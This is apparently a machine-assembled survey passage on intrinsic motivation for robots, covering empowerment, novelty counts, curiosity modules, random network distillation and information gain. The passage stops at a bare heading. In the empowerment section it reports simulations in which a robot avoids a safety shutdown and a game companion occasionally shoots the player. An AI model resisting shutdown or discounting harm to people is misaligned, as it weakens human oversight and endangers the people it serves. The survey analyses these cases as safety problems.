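# Curiosity, Information Gain and Learning Progress as Drives for Robots under Safety Constraints

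## Intrinsic motivation, empowerment and the idea of using them to make robots safe

Intrinsic motivation, in robotics and machine learning, is a drive that a machine computes from its own experience and model of the world rather than from a task set by someone else. Such a drive might lead a robot to visit places it has rarely been, repeat a movement for as long as it keeps improving, or stay in positions that leave it many options. Engineers want these drives partly because nobody can specify a goal in advance for every situation a robot will meet. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) argues that one of them, empowerment, could also give robots a general tendency to behave safely around people. Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what it later perceives. The paper briefly suggests that other intrinsic drives might serve the same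 purpose.

### Agents, rewards and models

In this literature, an agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a robot arm, a robot vacuum or a video game character. At each time step, the agent receives an observation through its sensors and picks an action. The action and other events in the world change the world's state, and the new state produces the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

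In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error and receives a number, the reward, at each step. It learns by changing its policy to increase the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. If a designer gives a delivery robot one point for each parcel it leaves at the right door, that point is an extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is calculated from the agent's own observations, actions and predictions. The algorithm treats both kinds alike, so a designer can add them together or use intrinsic reward alone.

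Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts the result of each action. A robot can use this model to compare actions before taking any of them. Most intrinsic rewards also require a world model. For instance, an agent can be rewarded for surprise only if it has first made a prediction.

### Uncertainty in bits

Three quantities from information theory recur in almost every drive. One is entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before it is observed. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0 bits, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*).

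Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose someone sets a light switch to on or off with equal probability. If the lamp always follows the switch, the switch's position gives 1 bit of information about the lamp. If the lamp runs on a timer instead, the position gives no information. If faulty wiring puts the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, the position gives only 0.53 bits.

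Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so it can measure how far a belief has moved. If an observer gave the lamp an even chance of being on, then saw the faulty switch go up and raised the chance to 90%, the belief has moved by 0.53 bits. This matches the previous figure because mutual information is this divergence between the belief after and the belief before, averaged over everything one might have learned. The divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions in the formula changes the result, in this case to 0.74 bits.

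Entropy can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data would remove. For example, a robot that has never pressed a switch may not know whether it turns on a lamp, and one press settles the matter. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that no amount of data removes, so the next toss of a fair coin still has 1 bit of entropy after a thousand tosses. Much of the trouble with curiosity in machines comes from drives that reward both kinds of uncertainty without distinguishing between them. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* points out that a reward for surprise can amount to a reward for seeking aleatoric uncertainty. A robot with such a reward could keep collecting it by tossing a coin indefinitely.

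### From psychology to machines

The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define it as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". In one of their examples, a student who does homework for fear of his parents is extrinsically motivated, and so is one who does it because she thinks it will help her career, even though nobody is making her. Only a student who does it out of curiosity and interest is intrinsically motivated. Experimenters often measure intrinsic motivation by telling participants that a task is over, leaving them alone with it and some distractions, and timing how long they spend on it. Ryan and Deci trace intrinsic motivation to innate needs, chiefly for competence and autonomy.

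In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan took a criterion from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne that is more usable for engineers. A drive is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, regardless of what they mean. By this criterion, a drive to find surprising situations is intrinsic. A drive to keep the battery charged is internal to the robot but not intrinsic, because it relies on someone having marked a particular sensor as the one that reads energy.

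The drive does not depend on the meaning of its inputs, so it can run on both a walking robot and a robot arm. The same property leads to the safety problem, because a drive that satisfies Berlyne's criterion has no term for damage, pain or people. It distinguishes a stacked cup from a broken one only by the sensor patterns they produce.

The standard way of sorting these drives goes back to Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, who set out a formal typology of computational approaches. Its two main classes are these:

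- Knowledge-based drives compare what the agent expected with what it observed. Novelty (how rarely the agent has met a state before), prediction error (how far an observation departs from the world model's prediction) and information gain (how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works) all belong here.
- Competence-based drives compare goals that the agent sets for itself with how well it reaches them. A robot arm that picks a point in space, tries to touch it and scores its own success is running on a drive of this kind.

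Oudeyer and Kaplan also describe a smaller "morphological" class of drives, which depend only on relations among current sensor and motor signals and not on anything the agent has learned. The literature uses the class labels inconsistently, most often for learning progress, the rate at which an agent's predictions or skills are improving. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* lists a reward for improving predictions as knowledge-based, while *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications* treats learning progress as the defining feature of competence-based methods. Both classifications are defensible because one can measure progress in either predictions or skills, so it is safer to compare drives by what they compute than by their class.

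### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It borrows the notion of channel capacity from communications engineering, the largest amount of information that a noisy line can carry reliably from sender to receiver. Here the sender is the agent's own actions, the receiver is its own sensors a little later, and the line between them is the world. In symbols,

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′),

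where s is the state the agent is in now, A is its action, S′ is what it observes afterwards, and p(a) is any way of distributing probability over the available actions. The result is in bits.

Suppose a robot faces a panel with two buttons. One lights a red lamp, the other lights a green one, and the robot's camera can tell the lamps apart. The robot can produce two distinguishable results, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons light the red lamp, empowerment drops to zero. Covering the camera has the same effect, because empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive. If instead each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, the robot has 0.53 bits, the same as for the faulty light switch. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when nothing is random, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can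 reach.

Because of the "max" in the formula, empowerment depends on the state the robot is in and not on the policy it follows there. Suppose the robot presses red every time. Its action never varies, so an observer of the lamps learns nothing about it, and the mutual information between action and outcome is zero. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because the maximum is taken over every way the robot could choose.

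An agent acts on empowerment by moving toward states that have more of it. In the simplest scheme, the agent predicts the state each available action would lead to, computes the empowerment of each state, and takes the action that leads to the highest. A robot choosing between a room with a working panel and a room with a dead one would go to the working panel. Once it is there, the drive does not favour either button. Salge and Polani give the example of a cliff, where an agent may prefer to stand where it could jump off but never jump, because it would have far fewer options at the bottom. If its footing is uncertain, it stands a little further from the edge because it might fall by accident. An agent that can no longer act has an empowerment of zero, so the drive needs no separate penalty for destruction.

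The designer has to choose two settings, one of which is the time horizon. Belikov gives the example of a device whose output depends on whether two successive actions differ. An agent finds no influence if it looks one action ahead and 1 bit if it looks two ahead. Most work therefore uses sequences of several actions. In a maze of ten by ten cells, with five possible moves per step and a horizon of five steps, Salge and colleagues report values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, which correspond to about 11 reachable cells in the worst positions and about 46 in the best. The drawback is that five moves over five steps already make 3,125 sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by five.

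The designer must also decide which sensors count towards empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the definition as a matrix that selects the parts of the future state the agent is to control. The choice can change behaviour completely. In a grid world with a box the agent can push, empowerment is higher near the box if the agent's sensors register where the box is. Otherwise, every cell has the same value and the drive gives the agent no direction.

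### Three kinds of empowerment in place of three laws

Salge and Polani started from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. They objected to the wording of such rules, because lawyers still argue over what "harm" means and a robot has much less knowledge to interpret it with. They also found the usual emergency stop too crude, since a robot that freezes while doing something vital can cause the injury the stop was meant to prevent. They wanted a quantity that a robot can compute in situations nobody foresaw. A person and a robot in the same world have two sets of actions and two sets of sensors between them, and Salge and Polani proposed that the robot maximise three of the resulting channels from actions to sensors.

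Robot empowerment measures how much the robot's actions can affect what its own sensors detect, and it serves as a proxy for self-preservation. Some evidence for this comes from a physical robot that Leu and colleagues built in 2013. It followed a person while consulting a map of its own empowerment, and it kept away from walls and from a narrow passage where it could have got stuck. However, in one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever it comes within a set distance of a human. Its empowerment there is zero, so in this small example a robot that maximises only its own empowerment keeps away from people and thereby avoids being switched off.

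The robot protects the person by acting to raise human empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what the person's sensors detect. In another simulation, a laser blocks the person's way but does not harm the robot. When the person comes near the beam, the robot's best position is in front of it, where it blocks the light so that the person can pass. When the robot is far away, its exact position does not affect the person's empowerment, so the drive gives it no guidance. Human empowerment is also low where the robot crowds the person, which gives the robot a reason to stay out of the way.

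Human-to-robot transfer empowerment measures how much the person's actions can affect the robot's sensor readings. Salge and Polani introduced it because nothing in the other two quantities stops a robot from drifting away once it is neither useful nor in danger. A robot can raise it by responding consistently to the person, which would let the person learn to direct it by gesture. In the simulation with the safety shutdown, it is highest in a ring around the person, just where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall, because the person gains control over where the robot goes at the expense of the robot's own control. Two of the three drives therefore conflict over the off switch, and the outcome depends on how the designer weights them.

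Weighting the three is awkward. A strict ranking like Asimov's would not work, because the robot could nearly always find some tiny gain in human empowerment to pursue and would never get to the other two. The demonstrations use a weighted sum instead. In a simple dungeon game, a computer-controlled companion driven by such a sum first saved itself from an enemy while the player took minor damage, then killed the enemy that threatened the player. Salge and Polani defend this as reasonable, since the player keeps a useful companion. They conjecture, without proof, that human empowerment alone, computed over a long enough horizon, would produce the other two behaviours, because a broken or unresponsive robot is of little use.

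### What the proposal leaves open

They treat the horizon, or how far ahead the robot looks, as the critical limit. A robot looking a few steps ahead may stop a bullet or a fall, but it cannot recognise a restriction that is unwelcome now and beneficial later, such as a law to protect the environment. Salge described a cruder case in a Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*. When the player had ten health points to spare, losing eight or nine did not reduce what the player could do in the next few moves, so the companion gave the loss no weight and occasionally shot the player. The researchers fixed this by making lost health reduce the player's abilities. But someone first had to notice the problem and then define the harm in terms of lost options, which is close to the case-by-case specification that the method was supposed to avoid.

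The robot also needs a model of the human that covers which object in view is a person and what that person can do and perceive. Errors in this model change the robot's behaviour a good deal. At first, the game companion's model treated the player's actions as random, so the player might shoot it at any moment, and the companion always stayed out of the line of fire. It became less evasive once the researchers added a "trust assumption" that the player would never choose an action that destroyed the companion's empowerment. This assumption is a sensible default for a game, but it would sometimes be false for the people around a real robot.

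Randomness in the world and gaps in the robot's model lower empowerment in the same way, so a robot that is still learning will tend to undervalue whatever it does not yet understand, including other agents. Empowerment does little to fill those gaps. Salge and colleagues say it is not designed for exploration and call it a complement to curiosity.

Salge and Polani do not claim a "complete and sufficient account" of ethical robot behaviour, and they treat safety, at this stage, as secondary to a robot's main job. Their evidence is a set of small simulations and games, plus the one robot that used a map of its own empowerment while following a person by rules its programmers had written. In 2017 Salge said the full scheme had not yet been put on a real robot because calculating channel capacity far ahead in a rich environment takes too much computation. The formalism, as I read it, also has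 a deeper gap that unlimited computing power would not close, because it maximises all three quantities and treats none of them as a limit. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain for the robot can outweigh a loss for the person, and the method sets no cap on that loss.

Even so, Salge and Polani wrote that their concepts "might also be adaptable to alternative intrinsic motivation methodologies", and they repeated the suggestion in the paper's last sentence. They name artificial curiosity and learning progress among the candidates. By their account, such drives usually share four properties: they depend on no particular task, the agent can compute them from its own point of view, they carry over to many kinds of body, and they reflect the body they run on. These are good reasons to want such a drive in a robot, but none of them concerns safety. Empowerment has an obvious protective reading,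 since harming people usually takes options away from them, but it is much less obvious what the protective reading of curiosity would be. The 2017 paper does not discuss which of the other drives could serve, how someone would have to adapt them, or what constraints would have to come from outside.

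## Curiosity as novelty and prediction error

Novelty and prediction error are the two simplest exploration drives. Engineers adopted them because in many tasks the extrinsic reward comes so late that an agent trying random actions never receives any, and so has nothing to learn from.

### Counting visits

In a world with few states, the agent can count its visits N(s) to each state s and receive a bonus of 1/√N(s). The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of n samples shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus tracks how uncertain the agent still is about a state. If the agent counts pairs of state and action, theorists can also prove a limit on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible.

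A robot with a camera cannot use such a tally, because no two images match exactly and almost every count stays at zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced it with a "pseudo-count". They train a density model, which gives each image a probability according to how well it fits the images seen so far. Call this probability ρ before the model trains on the new image and ρ′ afterwards. The pseudo-count is the ordinary count that would have produced the same rise:

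N̂(s) = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If the probability rises from 2% to 2.97%, the formula gives 2, as if the agent had seen the image twice in 100 frames. If it rises to only 2.01%, the formula gives about 196, because one more example hardly changes what the model expects.

Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a road. The agent left the chicken standing for 250,000 frames, sent it across the road for the next 250,000, then repeated the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and rose with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts (about 1,285 for the far side and 140,000 for the starting position) but were in the right order.

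The bonus made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms where points are so rare that most earlier agents scored close to zero. An agent using pseudo-counts learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run reached 6,600 points. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists conditions the density model must meet for the method to work, including that training on an image must not lower the probability the model assigns to it, and that the model's learning must slow down over time. The density model also determines which states count as similar, and Bellemare and colleagues left open how to choose the model.

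### Rewarding wrong predictions

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a controller that learns alongside a world model. The model predicts the sensor readings that will follow each action, and the controller's reward grows with the prediction error. The controller therefore seeks out situations the model predicts badly. As the model trains on them, its error falls and so does the reward. Schmidhuber called the two phases curiosity and boredom. In another paper that year he proposed rewarding the improvement in predictions instead, which is the origin of learning progress as a drive.

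Prediction error works poorly as a reward when it is measured on raw images. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves in a breeze. The agent can never predict where each leaf will be, so it keeps earning reward for watching them, even though the leaves don't affect it. The paper's Intrinsic Curiosity Module measures the error on a compressed description of the image, and learns from the agent's own actions what to include in that description.

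The module has two parts, which are trained together. An inverse model receives two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. To do this, it learns to turn each image into a list of numbers, known as features. The features come to include the shift in viewpoint after a left turn because it helps identify the action, but training gives the network no reason to include the leaves, which do not help. A forward model takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the next features. The intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the predicted and actual features, multiplied by a constant.

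Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover things the agent controls and things it cannot control that may affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. The inverse model only ensures that the features cover the first group. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) identify this as a possible weakness in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. It could matter for safety, since a person walking up to a robot belongs to the second group. The drive might give the robot no reason to attend to people until its own actions visibly affected them.

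The first tests took place in VizDoom, a 3D game environment, where the game's only reward was one point for finding a vest in a nine-room map. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it always learned the task with the curiosity module and never without it. From 350 steps away, the agent with the module achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, while a version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. In Super Mario Bros., with curiosity as its only reward, the agent got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying cut it off from new parts of the game. It never got past a pit that takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross. On a harder level, the agent could not pass a certain point and had already learned to predict everything before it. As in the boredom that Schmidhuber described, it then received so little reward that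 its policy got worse.

The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, without any task reward, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With features learned from actions, the curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies lasted so long that they broke the game emulator. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and progress tend to coincide. Kitchens and factory floors aren't designed that way, so game scores probably overstate how useful curiosity would be to a robot.

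### Random Network Distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) computes a curiosity bonus without predicting the future. It uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce that list. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The predictor does well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty, much as a pseudo-count does.

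The design follows from an analysis of why predictions fail. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may not have found the best fit. Only a shortage of examples is a good reason to explore. A fixed target always gives the same output for the same observation, which removes the randomness, and the designer can build a predictor capable of matching the target.

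In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm without a bonus averaged 2,497, and the average human score was 4,753. One longer run visited all 24 rooms and reached 17,500 points. The method was the first to beat the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Results in other games were mixed. In Pitfall! the agent found no positive reward, and in Private Eye it scored 8,666 against a human average of 69,571.

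The bonus worked well for short-range decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but poorly for long plans. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the final room lies behind two doors. The agent has to leave easier doors shut to save keys for those two, and it rarely discovered this strategy.

### Adding curiosity to a task

Most applications add the intrinsic reward to the reward for a task:

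r = r_ext + β r_int,

where β sets how much curiosity counts. Designers usually find β by trial: Bellemare and colleagues used 0.05 after a rough search, and the large-scale study used 0.01 without tuning. The right value also depends on the size of the intrinsic reward, which varies between environments and over the course of training. Random Network Distillation therefore divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary. When it works, the sum can turn an impossible task into a routine one. In a nine-room maze with a single point at the goal, agents with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents that also had curiosity typically ended up reaching it every time.

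The curiosity reward and the task reward can also need different treatment when a game ends. Burda and colleagues counted curiosity rewards across games, because an agent that would lose all future novelty when a game ended would avoid difficult manoeuvres. They counted task rewards only within each game, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, end the game on purpose and repeat. These choices suit a simulator, where a game can restart without consequence, but a robot that breaks something can't undo the damage by restarting.

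Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a permanent bonus can also pull the final policy away from the best solution to the task, and note that designers can shrink β over time. They add that maximising the sum is equivalent to maximising task reward subject to a minimum amount of exploration. This minimum is a constraint, but it does not limit harm as a safety constraint would.

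### The noisy television

A robot that tosses a coin forever to collect surprise is an example of the noisy-television problem, named after a television that shows static. Suppose a robot can either watch a screen that shows a new coin toss each time or press one of four buttons on a machine. Each button lights a lamp in one of four colours. The colour for a given button never changes, but at first the robot has no idea which it is. The reward is the surprise in bits, −log₂ of the probability that the robot's world model assigned to what happened.

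The first press of each button gives a reward of 2 bits, because the model gave each colour a probability of one in four. After that, the model can predict that button's colour and further presses give no reward, so the machine yields 8 bits in total. Each look at the screen gives 1 bit, because no prediction can do better than 50–50. The screen's total reward passes the machine's at the ninth look and keeps growing without limit.

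According to the large-scale study, even an agent with a perfect world model receives an average reward equal to the entropy of each transition, so it seeks out the most random transitions it can find. A deterministic world can have the same effect if the model is too simple or the sensors miss something important.

Counting visits keeps the agent from getting stuck on the coin screen, which has only two pictures. After 100 looks the agent has seen each about 50 times, and the bonus is down to about 0.14. Counting works less well on static, because even a screen of ten by ten black or white dots has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, so nearly every look is a first visit. Whether a pseudo-count treats all static as the same thing depends on the density model.

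In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues implemented the thought experiment by placing a television in the maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The second team encountered the problem unintentionally. Their version of Montezuma's Revenge sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, to stop it from memorising a sequence of moves. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could not predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. It averaged 400 points, well below the agent with no bonus.

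Features learned from actions help when the noise is unrelated to the agent. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module still solved the task perfectly, while pixel prediction did much worse. These features fail when the agent can trigger the noise itself, presumably because a sudden change of picture then helps identify the action. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested this with a simulated car in a valley. They added a control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. They then measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited.

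| What the agent is rewarded for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting features learned from actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error in copying a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus the model's own estimate of the noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Distance from the nearest remembered state | 82.2% | 53.5% |

Random Network Distillation lost a smaller share of its coverage than the action-based features did, but it covered less than half of the range even without noise. Subtracting the estimated noise is the most direct remedy, since it aims to leave only the error that more data would remove, but the agent must first learn how noisy each situation is. In another test by Hou and colleagues, on images of handwritten digits, this took about 400 training steps, and until then the reward differed between random and predictable transitions.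 The experiments were small, with five runs per method for the car, and Hou and colleagues were promoting a competing method based on learning progress, which kept 67.0% coverage with noise. Still, noise harmed every method in the table, which is a good reason to look at learning progress and at information gain, the other main remedy.

### Where the methods stand now

Random Network Distillation was still a standard baseline in 2025, and researchers were still working to fix its flaws. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) shows that the method's bonuses are uneven before the agent has any experience to justify a difference, and become inconsistent again after long training. Its remedy is to train the predictor on a random distribution of targets instead of a single one. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the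 target's output from a normal distribution, which allows an analysis of how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent, although a neural network tends to give similar states similar outputs.

Physical robots have also used these drives, mostly through models trained in simulation. In *Autonomous Embodied Agents*, Bigazzi (2023) trained agents to explore indoor spaces with a reward for prediction error, and with another for actions that greatly change the agent's internal picture of its surroundings. The thesis also reports that simulation-trained models performed worse on a low-cost robot than in simulation. Training in simulation keeps the riskiest phase of exploration away from real objects, but a robot that keeps learning after deployment loses that protection.

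### One family of novelty rewards

Researchers chose most of these formulas because they worked. Nedergaard and Morales Araya (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, asked which formulas are possible if the reward must depend on the agent's information about the world and not on how the agent encodes it. They prove that, under their requirements, the reward for a state must grow as the share of time the agent spends there shrinks, with each further increase in rarity adding less than the one before. They then require that changing β move the agent along the most natural path between pursuing the task and visiting all states equally. This leaves a family of formulas with one adjustable number, α.

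Two settings of α give methods that other researchers had derived in different ways. At α = 0, the reward is proportional to one over the square root of the state's visit count. At α = −1, it is proportional to the logarithm of one over the state's share of visits, and the agent maximises the entropy of its visits by spreading its time as evenly as it can. If one state takes up 1% of the agent's time and another takes up 25%, the square-root rule gives the rarer state five times the reward of the other, and the logarithmic rule gives it about 3.3 times.

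A two-state example shows the effect of β. Suppose only the second state gives a task reward, which is 1, and the agent can divide its time freely between the two states. At α = −1 and β = 1, the best policy spends 27% of its time in the first state. Lowering β to 0.2 reduces this to less than 1%.

The theorem does not identify the best α, which Nedergaard and Morales Araya leave to experiment. Schmidhuber's reward for prediction error fits the scheme only after an extension. The choice of α makes little difference to safety, because every setting gives two equally rare states the same reward, even if one is the bottom of a staircase.

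## Information gain

Information gain rewards an agent for what it learns from an observation about how the world works. A robot with this reward would still earn 8 bits from the machine with four buttons, because the first press of each button reveals a rule the robot did not know. It would earn nothing from the screen of coin tosses if it already knew the coin was fair, because another toss would not change its beliefs about the coin.

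To compute the reward, the agent needs beliefs about something unknown, such as how often a movement succeeds or what the weights of its world model should be. Call the unknown θ. Given its history h, the agent has a probability for each possible value of θ. It takes an action a, observes s′ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one:

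IG = KL( p(θ | h, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) ).

The expected information gain is the average of this quantity over everything the agent might observe next. It equals the mutual information between the next observation and the unknown:

EIG = I(S′; θ | h, a) = H(S′ | h, a) − E[ H(S′ | h, a, θ) ].

The first term on the right is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the true θ. The second term is therefore the aleatoric part, and subtracting it leaves the epistemic part. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 as a way to value experiments.

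### A latch with an unknown success rate

Suppose a robot is learning to open a cupboard latch. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability θ, and at first the robot considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected gain from the first attempt takes three steps to work out:

1. The robot gives success a probability of one half, so the outcome has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, and equals about 1.44 bits.)
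2. If the robot knew θ, the entropy would be −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ). Averaged over all values of θ, each of the two terms comes to ¼, which makes 0.5 nats.
3. The difference is 0.193 nats, or about 0.28 bits.

The other 0.72 bits of surprise come from randomness that the robot expects to remain however well it gets to know the latch.

*Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (Wu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for later attempts. For an outcome with two possibilities, the expected gain is approximately 1/(2N) nats, where N is the number of attempts so far, n, plus two for the uniform prior. This is roughly 1/(2n). The table shows the case where half the attempts succeed.

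| Attempts so far | Surprise at the next outcome (bits) | Expected gain (bits) | 1/(2n), converted to bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 | – |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0070 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00072 | 0.00072 |

A robot rewarded for surprise would receive just over 100 bits of reward from its first 100 attempts at the latch. The expected information gain from those attempts, calculated before the first one, is only about 2.7 bits. The expected gain from each further attempt never reaches zero, but it soon falls below what the robot could expect from investigating almost any other unknown in the room.

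### Measuring the gain before or after acting

An agent learns the actual gain from an action only after seeing the outcome, but it can compute the expected gain beforehand. If the latch opens on the first attempt, the robot expects it to open again with probability two thirds. A second success would give a gain of 0.10 bits, and a failure would give 0.38 bits. The expected gain from the second attempt is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities, or 0.20 bits.

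The failure also shows that information gain can differ from the reduction in uncertainty, since the two are equal only on average. After one success and one failure, the robot's belief about θ is slightly more spread out than after the success alone. The robot still receives the larger reward for the failure, because the failure changes its belief more.

A reward given after the agent gains information teaches it to return to places where it has already learned something and has less left to learn. With the expected gain, the agent can plan a route to a place it has never visited. But the expected gain depends on the agent's own predictions, so an agent with a poor model can misjudge where it has most to learn.

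### Approximations for large models

The latch has a single unknown, but a neural network can have millions of weights, too many for exact Bayesian updating. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates the update with a Bayesian neural network that stores a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single number. After each step, the method estimates how far the latest observation would shift these distributions and rewards the agent with the resulting divergence, which is the gain measured after the observation.

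Researchers tested information gain on simulated tasks that gave a reward only for success, such as driving a car out of a valley or making a two-legged "cheetah" run five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and agents given a bonus for prediction error also did badly. Agents given a bonus for information gain succeeded in most cases.

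The method also divides each gain by the median of recent gains. This keeps the bonus at a useful size, but it partly reverses the fading that makes information gain attractive. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the gains become alike once the model has learned everything, so the bonus no longer favours one place over another.

A substitute that takes less computation is an ensemble, several copies of the model with different random starts. Their disagreement indicates how much uncertainty remains after seeing the data. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, used this idea in an agent called Plan2Explore. Five small networks predict the features of the next image, and the intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions. The agent practises inside its world model to find sequences of actions that lead to disagreement, then carries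 them out in the environment.

The method can cope with a screen of coin tosses because each network minimises its squared error. With enough data, all five predict the average of the two pictures. None of them can predict the toss, but their predictions agree, so the reward disappears.

Plan2Explore explored 20 simulated control tasks from camera images alone, without any task reward. Sekar and colleagues then revealed each task's reward function and trained a policy inside the learned world model, with no further practice in the environment. The average score was 564 out of 1,000, compared with 489 for an agent that had explored by prediction error, 342 for one that had acted at random, and 695 for one that had received task rewards throughout. Scores varied widely between tasks, and in four of them random exploration did better than Plan2Explore.

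A separate test measured the value of planning ahead. On eight tasks, with a short period of practice on each, Plan2Explore averaged a score of 644. A version that used the same disagreement but could look only one step beyond its past experience averaged 259. Each result comes from only three runs, but a gap this large is good evidence that computing information gain in advance helps.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, found two weaknesses in ensembles. The first is that an ensemble can hold very little information. Treating five copies as the only possible truths reduces exploration to finding out which copy is right, which yields at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The second is double counting within a plan. Two attempts at a new latch yield 0.48 bits in total, but counting each as 0.28 bits gives 0.56, because this ignores that the second attempt teaches less than the first.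 Wu and colleagues describe the same error in teams, where several robots set off to investigate the same unknown and each expects the full gain.

The CIG method subtracts what the agent would already have learned from the earlier steps of a plan. In one set of multi-room mazes, it completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore. When Joseph and colleagues added random distractions that depended on the agent's actions, both ensemble methods kept succeeding in the maze tasks, while the other methods' success rates fell to nearly zero.

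### Gaussian processes and a guarantee

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near past data and grows with distance from them. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, used this property in a method called OPAX. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected gain about one predicted quantity is at most

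½ log₂(1 + σ²_model / σ²_noise) bits,

where σ_model is the model's uncertainty about the average outcome and σ_noise is the size of the randomness around it. If the model's uncertainty is ten times the noise, the formula gives 3.3 bits. If the two are equal it gives 0.5 bits, and if the uncertainty is a tenth of the noise it gives 0.007 bits. This last figure matches the latch after 100 attempts, because the average of 100 attempts has an error about a tenth as large as the noise in one.

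OPAX plans for the largest sum of these terms. Since the agent does not yet know how the world works, it plans optimistically, assuming that each uncertain outcome will be the one that teaches it most within the model's margin of error. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth systems, the model's uncertainty shrinks to zero in every state the agent can reach.

The theorem covers every state the agent can reach, which is troubling for safety because in some of those states the robot damages itself or something else. The method has no term for harm, and its proof assumes that the agent is reset after each episode.

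The OPAX experiments were all in simulation. In the hardest, a robot arm with seven joints explored a table with four blocks and then used its model to pick up, throw and flip them. OPAX did at least as well there as the best competing methods. On simpler tasks, it matched an agent trained for the specific task and clearly beat that agent on tasks the agent had not trained for.

### Adding information gain to a task

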